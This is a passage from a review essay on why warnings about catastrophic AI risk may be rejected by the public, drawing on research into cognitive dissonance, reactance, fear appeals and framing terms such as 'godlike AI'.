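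Students who argued freely for the policy ended up favouring it more than students who wrote about something else (2.60 against 2.14, *d* = 0.26), and they had felt more conflicted while writing. A defender of Festinger could still attribute this to dissonance, because his original theory was about inconsistency and later researchers made free choice central to it. However, the students may have persuaded themselves by thinking up good arguments. Those who felt more conflicted also tended to favour the policy less afterwards. This is some evidence against discomfort driving the change, but it isn't decisive, because people with strong views would both feel more conflict and be harder to persuade.

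Critics of the replication pointed out that students who were told to write still felt moderately free, so perhaps both groups experienced dissonance. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied that nine earlier studies had found even more perceived freedom in the equivalent group, and that the researchers had still counted those results as support for the theory. They also reviewed about a hundred earlier induced-compliance experiments, which had a median of 13.5 people per group. None had registered its analyses in advance, and none had the 86 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.43, which is typical of social psychology. Groups of 13 produce a significant result mostly when chance makes the effect look very large, so the large effects reported in this literature are weaker evidence for the theory than they seem.

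Sleegers and colleagues tested only one kind of experiment, so they don't claim to have refuted dissonance theory. They also worry that the theory is too flexible. If a participant's attitude doesn't change, a theorist can suggest that she trivialised the essay or blamed her discomfort on something else. The same problem arises with AI warnings, because the theory can explain the accountant's response whether she believes the warning, sneers at it or forgets it.

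Another commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, uses evidence from outside the laboratory, including military conscription, fraternity hazing and archival work on *When Prophecy Fails*, the 1956 book by Festinger and two colleagues about a group that expected the end of the world. People in these settings have far more at stake than a student writing for five minutes. But they weren't randomly assigned to them, so it is harder to tell what caused their beliefs.

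It is still reasonable to think people feel uncomfortable when their beliefs and actions conflict, and the replication found some sign of this. It is much less certain that the discomfort makes them change their beliefs. Dissonance can explain the failure of AI warnings only if the discomfort does change beliefs, and does so in people reading a news story, which is quite unlike writing an essay in a laboratory.

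### Dire climate warnings and the belief in a just world

*Apocalypse Soon* (Feinberg and Willer, 2011) tested warnings about climate change. It started from the idea that many people are deeply attached to the belief that the world is just, orderly and stable. A warning of terrible consequences contradicts this belief. People who hold it strongly can protect it by deciding that global warming isn't real, and they will then be less willing to do anything about it.

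Feinberg and Willer's first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. They measured the students' political attitudes, scepticism about global warming and belief in a just world, then gave each student a news article to read. The association's *Global Warming Warnings Can Backfire* reports that half of the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions, such as technology to reduce carbon emissions. According to a summary quoted by Blackman (2011) in *From Freakanomics*, the dire article made students with stronger just-world beliefs more sceptical, while the hopeful article reduced scepticism regardless of just-world belief.

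Scepticism increased among students who strongly believed in a just world, which is a narrower finding than the general claim that doom messages backfire. The estimate is rough because fewer than 50 people read each article, even before they were divided by belief. Students with stronger just-world beliefs may also differ from their peers in other ways. In a second experiment, Feinberg and Willer addressed this by strengthening the belief in some participants before showing them a dire message, which is a better test of whether the belief itself matters.

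The two articles also differed in more than one way, since one was frightening and offered no way out while the other was hopeful and described solutions. Students may have rejected the first because it was dire, or welcomed the second because it gave them hope. An article that described apocalyptic consequences and then solutions would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, as would a group that read nothing about the climate.

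Applying the result to AI is an inference. Extinction would kill everyone regardless of what they deserved, which strongly contradicts the belief in a just world, so people who hold that belief strongly might be especially inclined to reject the claim that the risk is so severe. But neither article described a superhuman machine, and extinction would be just as unfair if the AI that caused it were only as capable as an office worker.

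### How far a message can be from what people think

A warning may also fail because it is too far from what the audience already believes. Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith (1963), in *Communicator credibility and communication discrepancy as determinants of opinion change*, derived a prediction about this from dissonance theory. When someone whose judgement you respect disagrees with you, you feel dissonance, and you feel more of it the further apart your opinions are. You can reduce it by moving towards their opinion or by thinking less of them. It is hard to think less of a highly respected speaker, so a bigger gap should change your opinion more. If you respect the speaker less, a very large gap makes them easier to dismiss.

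They tested this with obscure modern poetry. Participants judged some verses and then read an opinion of one verse that differed from their own by a small, medium or large amount. Some believed the opinion came from the poet T. S. Eliot, and others that it came from a student at a teachers' college. Those who thought it was Eliot's changed their opinions more the further his was from theirs. Those who thought it was the student's changed their opinions more when the gap was medium than when it was small, but less again when it was large.

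If warnings about AI work the same way, whether a claim of godlike AI is too extreme depends on who makes it. A famous scientist might be most persuasive stating her full view, while an unknown campaigner might persuade more people with a more modest claim. However, the readers were judging a poem, so they had nothing to lose by changing their minds and did not have to think about anyone's death.

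The experiment also fits ordinary reasoning that involves no discomfort. If Eliot praises a poem that seems dreadful to you, you have probably missed something, but if an unknown student praises it, she may just be a poor judge of poetry.

### When doubt is reasonable

An extraordinary claim needs good evidence, and for most readers the main evidence is that somebody has made the claim. Its value depends on how likely the speaker would be to make the claim if it were false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the calculation:

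probability after hearing the claim = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

Here *p* is how likely the reader thought the claim was before reading it, *a* is the chance that the speaker would make the claim if it were true, and *b* is the chance if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will become powerful enough to kill everyone and will do so. If this is true, she thinks there is a 90% chance that any informed speaker would warn her. If it is false, she thinks there is a 30% chance that a speaker with a motive to exaggerate, such as an executive looking for investors, would still warn her, and a 5% chance that a speaker without such a motive would.

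- With a motive to exaggerate: 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.294) = about 6%
- Without one: 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.049) = about 27%

The same words from the disinterested speaker leave her more than four times as worried. Yet she would probably tell a pollster in both cases that she didn't believe the warning. The executive's warning would therefore look like a failure, even though it tripled her estimate. Her "no" isn't denial, because she has updated her estimate as she should.

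A second disinterested speaker would raise her estimate from 27% to about 87% if he reached his view independently. People who warn about AI read each other's work and attend the same conferences, so the real increase should be smaller.

A grand description can be evidence about the speaker. Suppose the reader thinks executives use the word "godlike" in two out of ten warnings when the danger is real, and in four out of ten when they are exaggerating. The word then halves the value of the executive's warning as evidence, and she puts the probability of the danger at about 3% instead of 6%. If she thinks exaggerators use it four times as often as honest executives do, she puts it at 1.5%, which is lower than before she read the warning. A warning can therefore backfire even when the reader reasons well, so backfire alone doesn't show that she is in denial.

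These numbers are made up, and few people do such sums when reading a newspaper. But audiences do think about motives. Hovland and Weiss (1951) discussed the hypothesis that people who suspect a communicator's motives at first discount what he tells them. The claim could then gain influence later if they remember it but forget who made it.

PauseAI's essay contains good reasons for starting with a low probability of catastrophe. Many people have predicted the end of the world, and all have been wrong so far. PauseAI also acknowledges that companies often lie, that many people in AI safety work for AI companies, and that billionaires fund some of the research. It still thinks people accept claims that AI risk is hype, or that those warning about it are a cult, mainly because the claims are comforting. This may be true of some people, but the essay includes no test of it. By the same reasoning,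 a campaigner could attribute any criticism to the critic's fear and never have to answer it.

Discomfort can also lead to doubt. A reader who badly wants the warning to be false may decide that every speaker has a motive to exaggerate, and so raise *b*, then do the rest of the calculation correctly. Her reasoning would look like ordinary disbelief to anyone who didn't ask how she chose the inputs.

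### The reasons people give

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed, which is evidence against the idea that most people reject a warning when it mentions extinction. The statement warns of a severe risk but doesn't describe AI in grand terms, so the poll can't show how calling AI "superhuman" would have affected agreement.

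Rethink Priorities then asked a new sample of 1,101 Americans to explain their answers. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the comments of the 342 who disagreed. One comment could contain several reasons.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | A typical comment, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | AI is nothing compared with war, pandemics or climate change |
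| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | The risk is overblown, though AI needs monitoring |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Siri can't even take down a text message reliably |
| Humans will stay in control | 8.8% | AI does only what people program it to do |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | People should embrace it |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | A computer has no consciousness or emotions |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | These people watch too many films |
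| AI has no body | 0.6% | It couldn't kill anyone without one |

The wording partly explains the most common reason. The statement puts AI next to pandemics and nuclear war, so anyone who thinks those are worse has a direct reason to disagree, even if they also worry about AI. As Rethink Priorities points out, such people might still support action on AI. Younger respondents gave this reason more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), and many of the comments mentioned climate change.

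Only about one in 35 of those who disagreed brought up science fiction as a reason, although Trippenbach and colleagues fear that audiences treat warnings about AI as fiction. Grander wording might have prompted more of these comments. The listed reasons also do not include a belief that the people behind the statement want money or attention, perhaps because the statement mentions no speaker.

These reasons look like ordinary disbelief, but Rethink Priorities warns that they may be rationalisations. People often don't know why they hold a view, and give a sensible-sounding reason when a researcher asks. They may also have several reasons, in which case rebutting one would not change their view. "Other problems matter more" could be an honest ranking of problems or trivialising like the accountant's, and "humans will stay in control" could be a judgement about the facts or a belief held for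 comfort.

Researchers could partly test whether people were rationalising their doubt by going back to the same people. AI systems can do far more now than in 2023, so someone whose doubt really rested on Siri's dictation that year should be less doubtful, while someone who was rationalising would have found a new reason by now.

### Looking for denial directly

Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson (2026), in *Risk Denial in the Age of AI*, expected to find people denying the risks but mostly found resignation. They interviewed 13 people, each of whom read one of three scenarios: a discriminatory algorithm, a leak of sensitive personal data or a blackout caused by AI. Many acknowledged the dangers but felt they had no way to affect them, and one asked, "Why expend the effort?" Afterwards, participants agreed less that AI is good for humanity (an average of 3.33 out of 10, down from 4.67) and more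 that companies need stricter regulation (9.42, up from 8.25).

A study of thirteen people with no control group can't show how common denial is, or even that the scenarios caused the changes. None of the scenarios involved superhuman AI or human extinction, which might create more pressure to deny the risk. But the interviews show that people can accept a warning and still do nothing. If resignation is common, more proof of the danger won't do much to get people to act.

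Drawing on earlier research, Meier and colleagues also describe three ways people deny risks: blaming other people, trusting their own ability to manage, and comparing the risk with something worse. The third closely resembles the most popular answer in the Rethink Priorities survey. Whether that answer counts as denial depends on why the person gave it, and we can't tell that from a survey comment.

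### An experiment that could tell them apart

To separate dissonance from disbelief, a researcher has to change how much people would lose by believing a warning without changing how likely the warning seems to be true. She could recruit people who rarely use AI and randomly give half of them a year's subscription to a chatbot and the other half a streaming subscription of the same value. Everyone would write a few lines about how a chatbot could be useful, so any self-persuasion would affect both groups equally. Before using the gift, each person would read either a standard warning about AI or an unrelated article.

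If people given a free chatbot subscription reject the warning more often than people given a free streaming subscription, ordinary doubt can't easily explain the difference, because having a subscription isn't evidence about whether AI will kill people. The researcher could also tell some participants that the flickering of the screen makes people tense, which gives them a harmless explanation for any discomfort they feel. And she could present the warning's author to some participants as someone who sells AI and to others as someone with nothing to gain.

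| What the researcher changes | Prediction if discomfort causes rejection | Prediction if ordinary doubt causes it |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot subscription instead of streaming | More rejection | No difference |
| A harmless explanation for feeling tense | Less rejection, especially among chatbot owners | No difference |
| An author who profits from AI | More rejection, especially among chatbot owners | More rejection, equally in both groups |

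The warning should describe the danger without telling anyone to stop using AI. Such a demand could also provoke reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that a message seems to threaten, and the researcher would struggle to tell the resulting anger from dissonance.

The researcher would need about 400 people in each group for a good chance of detecting an effect of *d* = 0.2, and several times as many to tell whether an effect is larger among chatbot owners than among the others. She should also decide in advance which answers count as rejection, because a chatbot owner might believe the warning but rate it as unimportant, or accept the argument but distrust the author. If she waited until she had seen the results and counted whichever answers had changed, they would almost always seem to support dissonance theory.

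The same design could test grand wording, with half of the warnings calling AI "godlike" and half describing the same powers in plain terms. If "godlike" puts people off by making them uncomfortable, it should do so mainly among chatbot owners. An equal effect in both groups would make it more likely that readers are treating the word as a sign of exaggeration.

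## Reactance and fear as reasons for rejecting a warning

A reader may reject a warning about AI because it sounds like an order, a reaction psychologists call reactance. She may also find the warning so frightening, and feel so unable to act on it, that she prefers not to think about it. Psychologists explain this second reaction with theories about fear appeals, which are messages that try to persuade people by describing a danger. Almost all the evidence on both reactions comes from messages about health and the climate.

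### From a threatened freedom to a rejected message

The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory of reactance in 1966. Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025), in *When Visual Communication Backfires*, set it out as a chain of four steps. Here it is applied to a student who writes her coursework with a chatbot and reads "You must stop using AI before it destroys us":

1. Freedom. She believes she may use the chatbot if she likes.
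2. Threat. The sentence puts pressure on her to stop.
3. Reactance. She feels an urge to get the freedom back.
4. Restoration. She can restore it directly, by using the chatbot more than before. She can also restore it indirectly, by deciding that the writer is a fanatic, denying the danger or rejecting the whole message.

Direct restoration is clearly backfire, but indirect restoration may not be. A student who calls the writer a fanatic after reading the message might already have thought that of anyone who worries about AI.

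People also value the freedom to hold opinions. According to *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015), a message can threaten someone's freedom to hold an attitude, change it, or take no position. So a warning about AI can provoke reactance in someone who never uses it, if the tone implies that they aren't entitled to disagree. This can happen even when the message fits their beliefs or is in their interest.

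In 2005 James Dillard and Lijiang Shen argued that reactance, which Brehm had thought researchers could not measure directly, could be measured as a mixture of anger and negative thoughts. Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues used this approach in *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (2021). To measure the threat, they asked people how far they agreed with four statements, including "The message threatened my freedom to choose" and "The message tried to pressure me". Four more statements covered anger (irritated, annoyed, aggravated, angry). Another three, from a different scale, covered whether the person's thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable, negative or bad. The reactance score is the average of the anger and thought items.

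The threat and anger items distinguish reactance from the ordinary disbelief of someone who thinks superhuman AI is unlikely better than negative thoughts do. Negative thoughts alone would be a poor measure of reactance, because someone who calmly finds an argument weak has them too.

Hachaturyan and colleagues randomly assigned 4,013 British adults to watch one of five short cartoons. Three gave the same advice about cutting down on sugar, narrated by a child, her mother or a doctor. The other two were about sunscreen and earthquakes.

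| Video | Threat to freedom (1–5) | Reactance (1–5) | Agreement with the message (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 1.46 | 1.56 | 3.79 |
| Sunscreen | 1.83 | 1.76 | 4.28 |
| Sugar, three narrators | 2.20 to 2.34 | 1.95 to 2.03 | 4.14 to 4.22 |

Even gentle advice provoked some reactance, and a child narrator provoked no less of it than a doctor did. But a score of 2 on this scale means "disagree", so the typical viewer of the sugar video was not angry, and most viewers agreed with its advice. A statistically reliable rise in reactance therefore doesn't show that a message failed.

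### Which parts of an AI warning threaten a freedom

According to Brehm's theory, a grand description of AI should not provoke reactance by itself. If somebody tells a student that AI will soon be godlike, she may find the claim absurd, thrilling or terrible, but nobody has told her what to do or think. Other parts of the warning are more likely to provoke it.

| Sentence in a warning | Freedom it may threaten |
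|---|---|
| AI will soon be godlike. | None |
| AI will soon be godlike, and no serious person doubts it. | To hold a different opinion |
| You must stop using chatbots. | To use them |
| Governments must ban chatbots. | To use them in future |
| Companies are building AI that will make your decisions for you. | To run her own life, but the companies threaten it, not the writer |

In the last row, reactance might help a warning. A reader who resents pressure could direct her anger at the companies and support regulation as a way to regain her freedom. Grand wording might even strengthen this reaction, since a godlike machine would threaten more of her freedoms than a clever one. This follows from the theory, but applying it to AI messages is a guess.

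Reactance researchers often compare a mild request with a forceful one. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), which borrowed Dillard and Shen's procedure to test language models, contrasts "consider doing it responsibly" with "you have to stop it". Both versions present the same facts about the behaviour. AI warnings could likewise make mild or forceful demands while describing the technology identically.

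Pictures can also make people feel pressured. Bünzli and colleagues showed Swiss residents advertisements about cutting carbon emissions, in two experiments with 240 and 259 participants. Some advertisements showed a person from below, so that they seemed to loom over the viewer. Others showed an angry face, or cars marked with a cross beside a train marked with a tick. Viewers felt that these images threatened their freedom more than gentler versions did, and the images were associated with more reactance and less persuasion. Political conservatives felt more threatened than liberals by all the advertisements, but the harsher images had no greater effect on them than on liberals. Participants in the first experiment saw both versions of each advertisement, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing.

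People do not always react badly to an overbearing tone. In *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues (2022) tested nutrition advice on 1,947 people drawn at random from the Dutch population register. Some of the advice named the institutions behind it, and some also used language that readers might find patronising, such as "Everyone should know this". The patronising version provoked reactance on only one of seven measures. Much of the earlier work used small samples of volunteers, so this result is a good reason not to expect a large effect from tone alone.

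### Certainty about alcohol and cancer

Many people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe say that it "will" happen, and some of their critics recommend saying "could" instead. Rohde, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Message reactance as a mediator of effects*, studied a similar choice in warnings about alcohol. In February 2023 they randomly assigned 799 American adults from an online panel to read either that alcohol causes cancer (407 people) or that it "may" cause cancer (392 people). Each message had four versions, some with phrases such as "increases the risk of" in place of "causes", and the analysis pooled them.

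Participants then rated three statements on a five-point scale: that the message tried to manipulate them, that it annoyed them, and that it exaggerated the health effect. Rohde and colleagues averaged these ratings into a reactance score and calculated how the wording influenced beliefs by two routes.

- The certain wording raised reactance by 0.27 points.
- Each extra point of reactance went with a drop of 0.40 points in how certain people thought the link between alcohol and cancer was. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.11.
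- Apart from reactance, the certain wording raised perceived certainty by 0.54 points.
- The net effect was 0.54 − 0.11, or a gain of 0.43.

For perceived cancer risk, the corresponding figures were a gain of 0.37, a loss of 0.13 and a net gain of 0.24. The wording that expressed certainty annoyed people but was still more convincing overall. Reporting only the annoyance would mislead communicators about which wording to use.

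The size of the loss is doubtful. Someone who thinks a health effect is "overblown" is expressing disbelief, so this item partly measures the belief that reactance supposedly reduced. The experiment randomised the wording but not how annoyed people were, so existing doubts about the link may have made the message more annoying. Rohde and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't establish the causal chain. Their study also had no group that read no message, so it can't establish whether either wording backfired.

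The measured gain may also be overstated. The questions began "Based on this message", so a reader could answer that the link is very certain because the message said so, without believing it.

Heavy drinkers provide a test of the theory. They have more to lose by accepting the warning, so one would expect them to be angrier if people were defending their freedom to drink. But the certain wording raised their reactance by almost the same amount as other people's (0.26 against 0.27), although it convinced them less (a gain of 0.31 against 0.80, leaving reactance aside). The study included only 234 heavy drinkers, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

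This suggests that an AI warning that says "will" might convince more readers than one that says "could", but also irritate some of them. The inference is shaky because doctors have established that alcohol causes cancer, whereas experts disagree about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. Readers who know this have more reason to think a confident AI warning is overblown, so the drawbacks of sounding certain could be much greater.

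### Fear with and without something to do

The most widely used account of how people respond to frightening messages is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. It builds on earlier models in which people respond to the danger and to their own fear at the same time.

A reader first judges how bad a threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she loses interest. If it worries her, she considers whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). A smoker may be sure that quitting would protect him but equally sure that he can't quit.

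How people respond depends on this second judgement, as *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* explains. When the threat and efficacy both seem high, people try to control the danger, for example by looking for information or getting vaccinated. When the threat seems high but efficacy seems low, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing it down or rejecting the message. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of frightening stories about alcohol, describes fear control as working through reactance, so researchers don't always separate the two explanations. The difference matters to communicators because a softer tone might calm an angry reader but would not give a reader who feels helpless a way to reduce the danger.

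Calling AI godlike lowers readers' sense of efficacy, their belief that they can do something about the threat. The word makes the threat seem as large as possible, and in most stories a person who fights a god loses. A reader who pictures a machine that can outthink every army will reasonably conclude that writing to a politician is useless. On Witte's model, the more convinced she is of the machine's power, the harder she will try not to think about it.

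But the letter isn't a weapon against the machine. It is meant to stop people from building one, and they are ordinary people with offices, suppliers and governments. A grand description lowers efficacy mainly if the reader thinks the machine already exists or nobody can prevent it. Hogarth's essay on God-like AI said that nobody had built it yet, which is a useful sentence for this purpose. Here is an invented warning that omits this kind of information:

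> Companies are racing to build godlike AI. It could outthink every government on earth, and it could kill everyone, including you and your family.

A second version adds an efficacy statement:

> Companies are racing to build godlike AI. It could outthink every government on earth, and it could kill everyone, including you and your family. Nobody has built it yet, and doing so would take enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which governments can find and inspect. Your representative can vote for a law that requires these inspections, and you can ask them to in a five-minute phone call.

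The sentences about data centres and the law concern response efficacy, and the phone call concerns self-efficacy. A fair experiment would add equally long, neutral information about data centres to the first version. It would also measure how powerful the AI seemed to all readers, since the extra sentences might work by making the AI seem less godlike.

Response efficacy is the hard part of a warning about AI. Someone who gets vaccinated protects herself even if nobody else does, but one phone call doesn't protect the caller from AI. She has to believe that enough other people will call, that politicians will listen, and that other countries will cooperate. Vance's worry that China might not join a pause was this kind of doubt, and it did not make him deny the danger, at least in public.

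An efficacy statement is different from reassurance. Telling readers that "experts are working on it" may calm them, but it makes the threat seem smaller and gives them no reason to act. A writer who thinks the chance of stopping AI is tiny can't honestly tell readers that their calls are likely to succeed, but she can say that calling is easy and explain how it might help.

### What happens when researchers frighten people

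The largest set of results comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Every study was an experiment that compared a more frightening message with a less frightening one, a neutral one or no message, and then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.35. If answers follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who saw the frightening message would score above the comparison group's average.

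| Type of message | Average effect (*d*) | Number of samples |
|---|---|---|
| With an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| Without one | 0.21 | 154 |
| Asks for a single action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Asks for repeated actions | 0.21 | 166 |

Frightening messages without an efficacy statement still worked, but only about half as well as those with one. This contradicts the strong reading of Witte's model, in which fear without efficacy is worse than no fear at all. A campaigner who has no good answer to "what can I do?" can expect a weaker effect, but perhaps not a harmful one. The second pair of rows suggests that a petition may be an easier request than years of activism.

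These comparisons are less reliable than the overall average. Efficacy statements were not randomly assigned to the 248 messages, so the messages that included them may have been better in other ways or about easier problems. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

They also tested whether a message can be too frightening. Only 21 samples could be used, because the comparison required studies with at least three levels of fear. The most frightening messages did about as well as the moderate ones (*d* = −0.05, with a range of −0.34 to 0.24), but results varied widely between samples. In one, 59 people who had already been vaccinated read either a very frightening or a moderately frightening message, and the more frightening one did far worse (*d* = −2.58). In another, it did far better (*d* = 1.06). The average suggests that warning of human extinction instead of a terrible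 accident might add little, but the more extreme warning could still be modestly more or less effective.

Messages that vividly described a threat's severity did not reliably change behaviour (−0.08 to 0.42) unless they also stressed the reader's personal risk (0.24 to 0.63). An extinction warning describes the worst possible outcome, which would include every reader. But a reader who thinks extinction very unlikely still won't feel at risk, so the writer also has to make the claim believable.

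Tannenbaum and colleagues reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire. They based this on averages across groups of studies, some of which used a milder warning for comparison, and individual studies found negative effects. The evidence was mostly about health, which was the subject of 202 samples with an average age of about 23. The 13 samples on environmental and social issues, the closest category to AI, had an average effect of 0.24, with a range of 0.02 to 0.45.

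*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a decades-long dispute over whether fear appeals work. Critics such as Gerjo Kok and colleagues argue that they provoke defensive reactions and work only in very rare cases. The two sides may disagree partly because they define success differently. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles, most published since 2020, and found generally favourable effects on attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated, and it found that a frightening version of the message made no difference to tetanus vaccination.

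### Warnings that mention death

Tannenbaum and colleagues also tested terror management theory, which Trippenbach and colleagues use to predict that people will reject talk of extinction. The theory assumes that people know they will die and would be very anxious if they thought about it often. It describes two defences. Right after a reminder of death, people push the thought away or find reasons why it doesn't apply to them. Later, when they are no longer consciously thinking about death, they protect their self-esteem and pursue long-term goals that make their lives feel worthwhile.

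So the theory predicts other reactions to a warning about death besides rejection. Someone might dismiss a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the shop, then feel more drawn to a cause a week later. If she is proud of her career in AI, she might also become more attached to it.

In the fear-appeal studies, 89 of the 248 samples received messages that mentioned death. If people reject such messages at first and respond better later, the effect should grow over time. On the same day, these messages had a small positive effect, averaging 0.16, compared with 0.34 for messages that didn't mention death. After more than two weeks, the average for messages that mentioned death was 0.35. This roughly fits the prediction, but the ranges overlapped, and Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the prediction as unsupported.

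The theory also predicts poor results when a message mentions death and asks people to give up something that makes them feel good about themselves, such as a suntan. The average effect of those messages was −0.11, the only negative one among the main groups. The range was −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could easily be zero or positive, and only six samples received a similar request without a mention of death. Tannenbaum and colleagues again found no support for the prediction, but with so few samples, the theory could still be right about this case. The case matters for AI because programmers and researchers take pride in work that a warning may ask them to stop.

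In 2022 the Many Labs 4 project, with 21 laboratories and about 2,200 participants, tried to reproduce a classic experiment supporting the theory, in which thinking about death made Americans more defensive of their country. It found no such effect, whether or not the original researchers had helped with the design. This result counts against the second defence more than the first. People could still push away a thought of extinction without becoming more patriotic, but that claim needs separate evidence.

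### Doom in 63 countries

Climate campaigners have argued for years about "doom and gloom" messages. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested one in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 messages or exercises, or to a control group that read a passage of literature. The doom-and-gloom message presented the consequences of climate change in a way meant to arouse negative emotions. Everyone then answered questions about their beliefs and the policies they supported, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about meat, dairy and carbon emissions. Finally, they could do up to eight pages of a tedious number-spotting task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page completed.

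Of the 11 messages, the doom message most increased people's stated willingness to share the fact, by 12.1 percentage points (9.8 to 14.6). Even some people who doubted climate change became more willing. But readers of the doom message completed fewer pages of the tree-planting task than the control group. A campaign that judged its messages only by sharing would have chosen this one and missed the fall in effort.

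The fall in tree planting has at least two possible explanations. The interventions that reduced it were also the ones that took longest, so participants may have run out of patience. When the researchers adjusted for time, five other interventions appeared to increase tree planting, but the doom message did not. Participants may instead have felt helpless, because someone who has just read about a planetary disaster may think planting a few trees is pointless. Witte's model predicts a similar response when threat is high and efficacy is low, but the study didn't measure helplessness.

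A later study that used the same kind of framing, *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, found some evidence of the opposite effect. Doom and gloom messages seemed to make people more motivated to put effort into helping the climate. The evidence for this was weaker than for the two interventions in the title, but it is enough to make any general rule about doom and effort premature.

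Vlasceanu and colleagues also found that, on average, none of the 11 interventions detectably reduced support for climate policies, but the doom message seemed to lower it among people with low to moderate belief in climate change (up to about 65 on a scale of 100). This apparent backfire fits Feinberg and Willer's finding that a dire article made some students more sceptical, and Vlasceanu's study had a control group. The result calls for caution because the researchers used a statistical model to estimate what people had believed beforehand. They also looked at 11 interventions and four outcomes across the whole range of belief, so the result could easily be due to chance.

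If something similar happens with AI, dramatic warnings would spread well and could reduce support for regulation among the people who most need persuading. But the climate participants were already convinced, with a mean belief of 85.7 out of 100. Many climate skeptics also have a political identity to defend, while fewer people have made up their minds about superhuman AI.

### What nobody seems to have measured

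A limited search found no study that measured reactance or efficacy among people reading warnings about AI risk. Two recent papers use related terms, but they study messages delivered by AI rather than warnings about it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) examines whether people in the United States and Britain feel that political outreach threatens their freedom, including when an AI conducts it. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) compares how much reactance chatbots provoke when they give feedback politely or bluntly.

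The resigned interviewees of Meier and colleagues sound like people with low efficacy, but none of them read a version that offered a remedy.

Researchers who already compare AI warnings could close much of this gap by also asking readers whether the message tried to pressure them, whether it made them angry or afraid, how likely they think the danger is, and whether anything they or their government could do would help. A reader who rejects a "godlike" warning and reports pressure and anger may be showing reactance. One who is afraid and thinks nothing would help is closer to Witte's fear control. One who feels calm and free to disagree but puts the danger at one in a million probably just doesn't believe the warning.

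## What changes when AI is called godlike, superhuman or superintelligent

A limited search found no experiment in which people read the same AI warning with and without the word "godlike", and none that compared "superintelligence" with a plainer description of the same machine. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence what either word adds to a warning. The closest evidence is an advocacy group's short report on alternative phrases, followed by experiments on everyday labels such as "algorithm" and "artificial intelligence". Psychological studies of how people react to machines that seem magical, superior to humans or faintly divine also suggest what a grand description might do.

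### Alternatives to "godlike AI"

In 2023 the Campaign for AI Safety, which wanted a moratorium on large-scale AI development, tried the phrase "God-like AI". Nik Samoylov reported in *Update from Campaign for AI Safety* that it did not resonate well, especially with older people. To find a better phrase, the group then compared phrases on how agreeable and how concerning they were.

| Phrase | Agreeableness, compared with "godlike AI" | Concern, compared with "godlike AI" |
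|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI species | Higher | Lower |
| AI that is smarter than us like we're smarter than 2-year-olds | Higher | Lower |
| Uncontrollable AI | Lower | Higher |
| Killer AI | Lower | Higher |

No phrase with a similar meaning did better on both counts, so the group kept "godlike AI" as a decent working term, particularly for younger audiences.

"Killer AI" and "uncontrollable AI" describe what might go wrong, so they mostly change how severe the risk sounds. The comparison with two-year-olds is more useful here because, like "godlike", it describes ability. People apparently found "godlike" more worrying than the toddler comparison but agreed with it less, as one would expect if the word alarms people but is also harder to believe.

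This evidence is weak because the group's update lists the results without sample sizes or scores. It also doesn't explain what "agreeableness" measured, so people may have disliked the sound of a phrase or disagreed with a sentence that contained it. The update also reports that the spelling "godlike AI" outperformed "God-like AI". The two spellings mean the same thing, so either the capital letter bothered some readers or the difference arose by chance, in which case the other differences could be due to chance too.

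Most British people take the idea of superintelligence seriously. Public First's *AI Safety* reports on a poll from before the 2023 global summit on AI safety, in which 65% thought an AI much smarter than humans was possible and most people, without any prompting, expected superintelligent AI to be highly dangerous. This is some evidence against Trippenbach and colleagues' fear that audiences will treat the subject as science fiction. It also suggests that a writer who uses the word "superintelligent" may convey danger before claiming there is any. To find out how much of the expected danger comes from the word itself, a pollster would have to ask a second group about the same machine in plainer language.

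### When the label is the only difference

Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022), in *Look! It’s a Computer Program! It’s an Algorithm! It’s AI!*, randomly assigned participants to different terms, but none of the terms was grandiose and no one read a warning. In the first experiment, 397 people, most of them in the United Kingdom, each rated one of ten terms without being told what the system did. The terms included "algorithm", "computer program", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" and "artificial intelligence".

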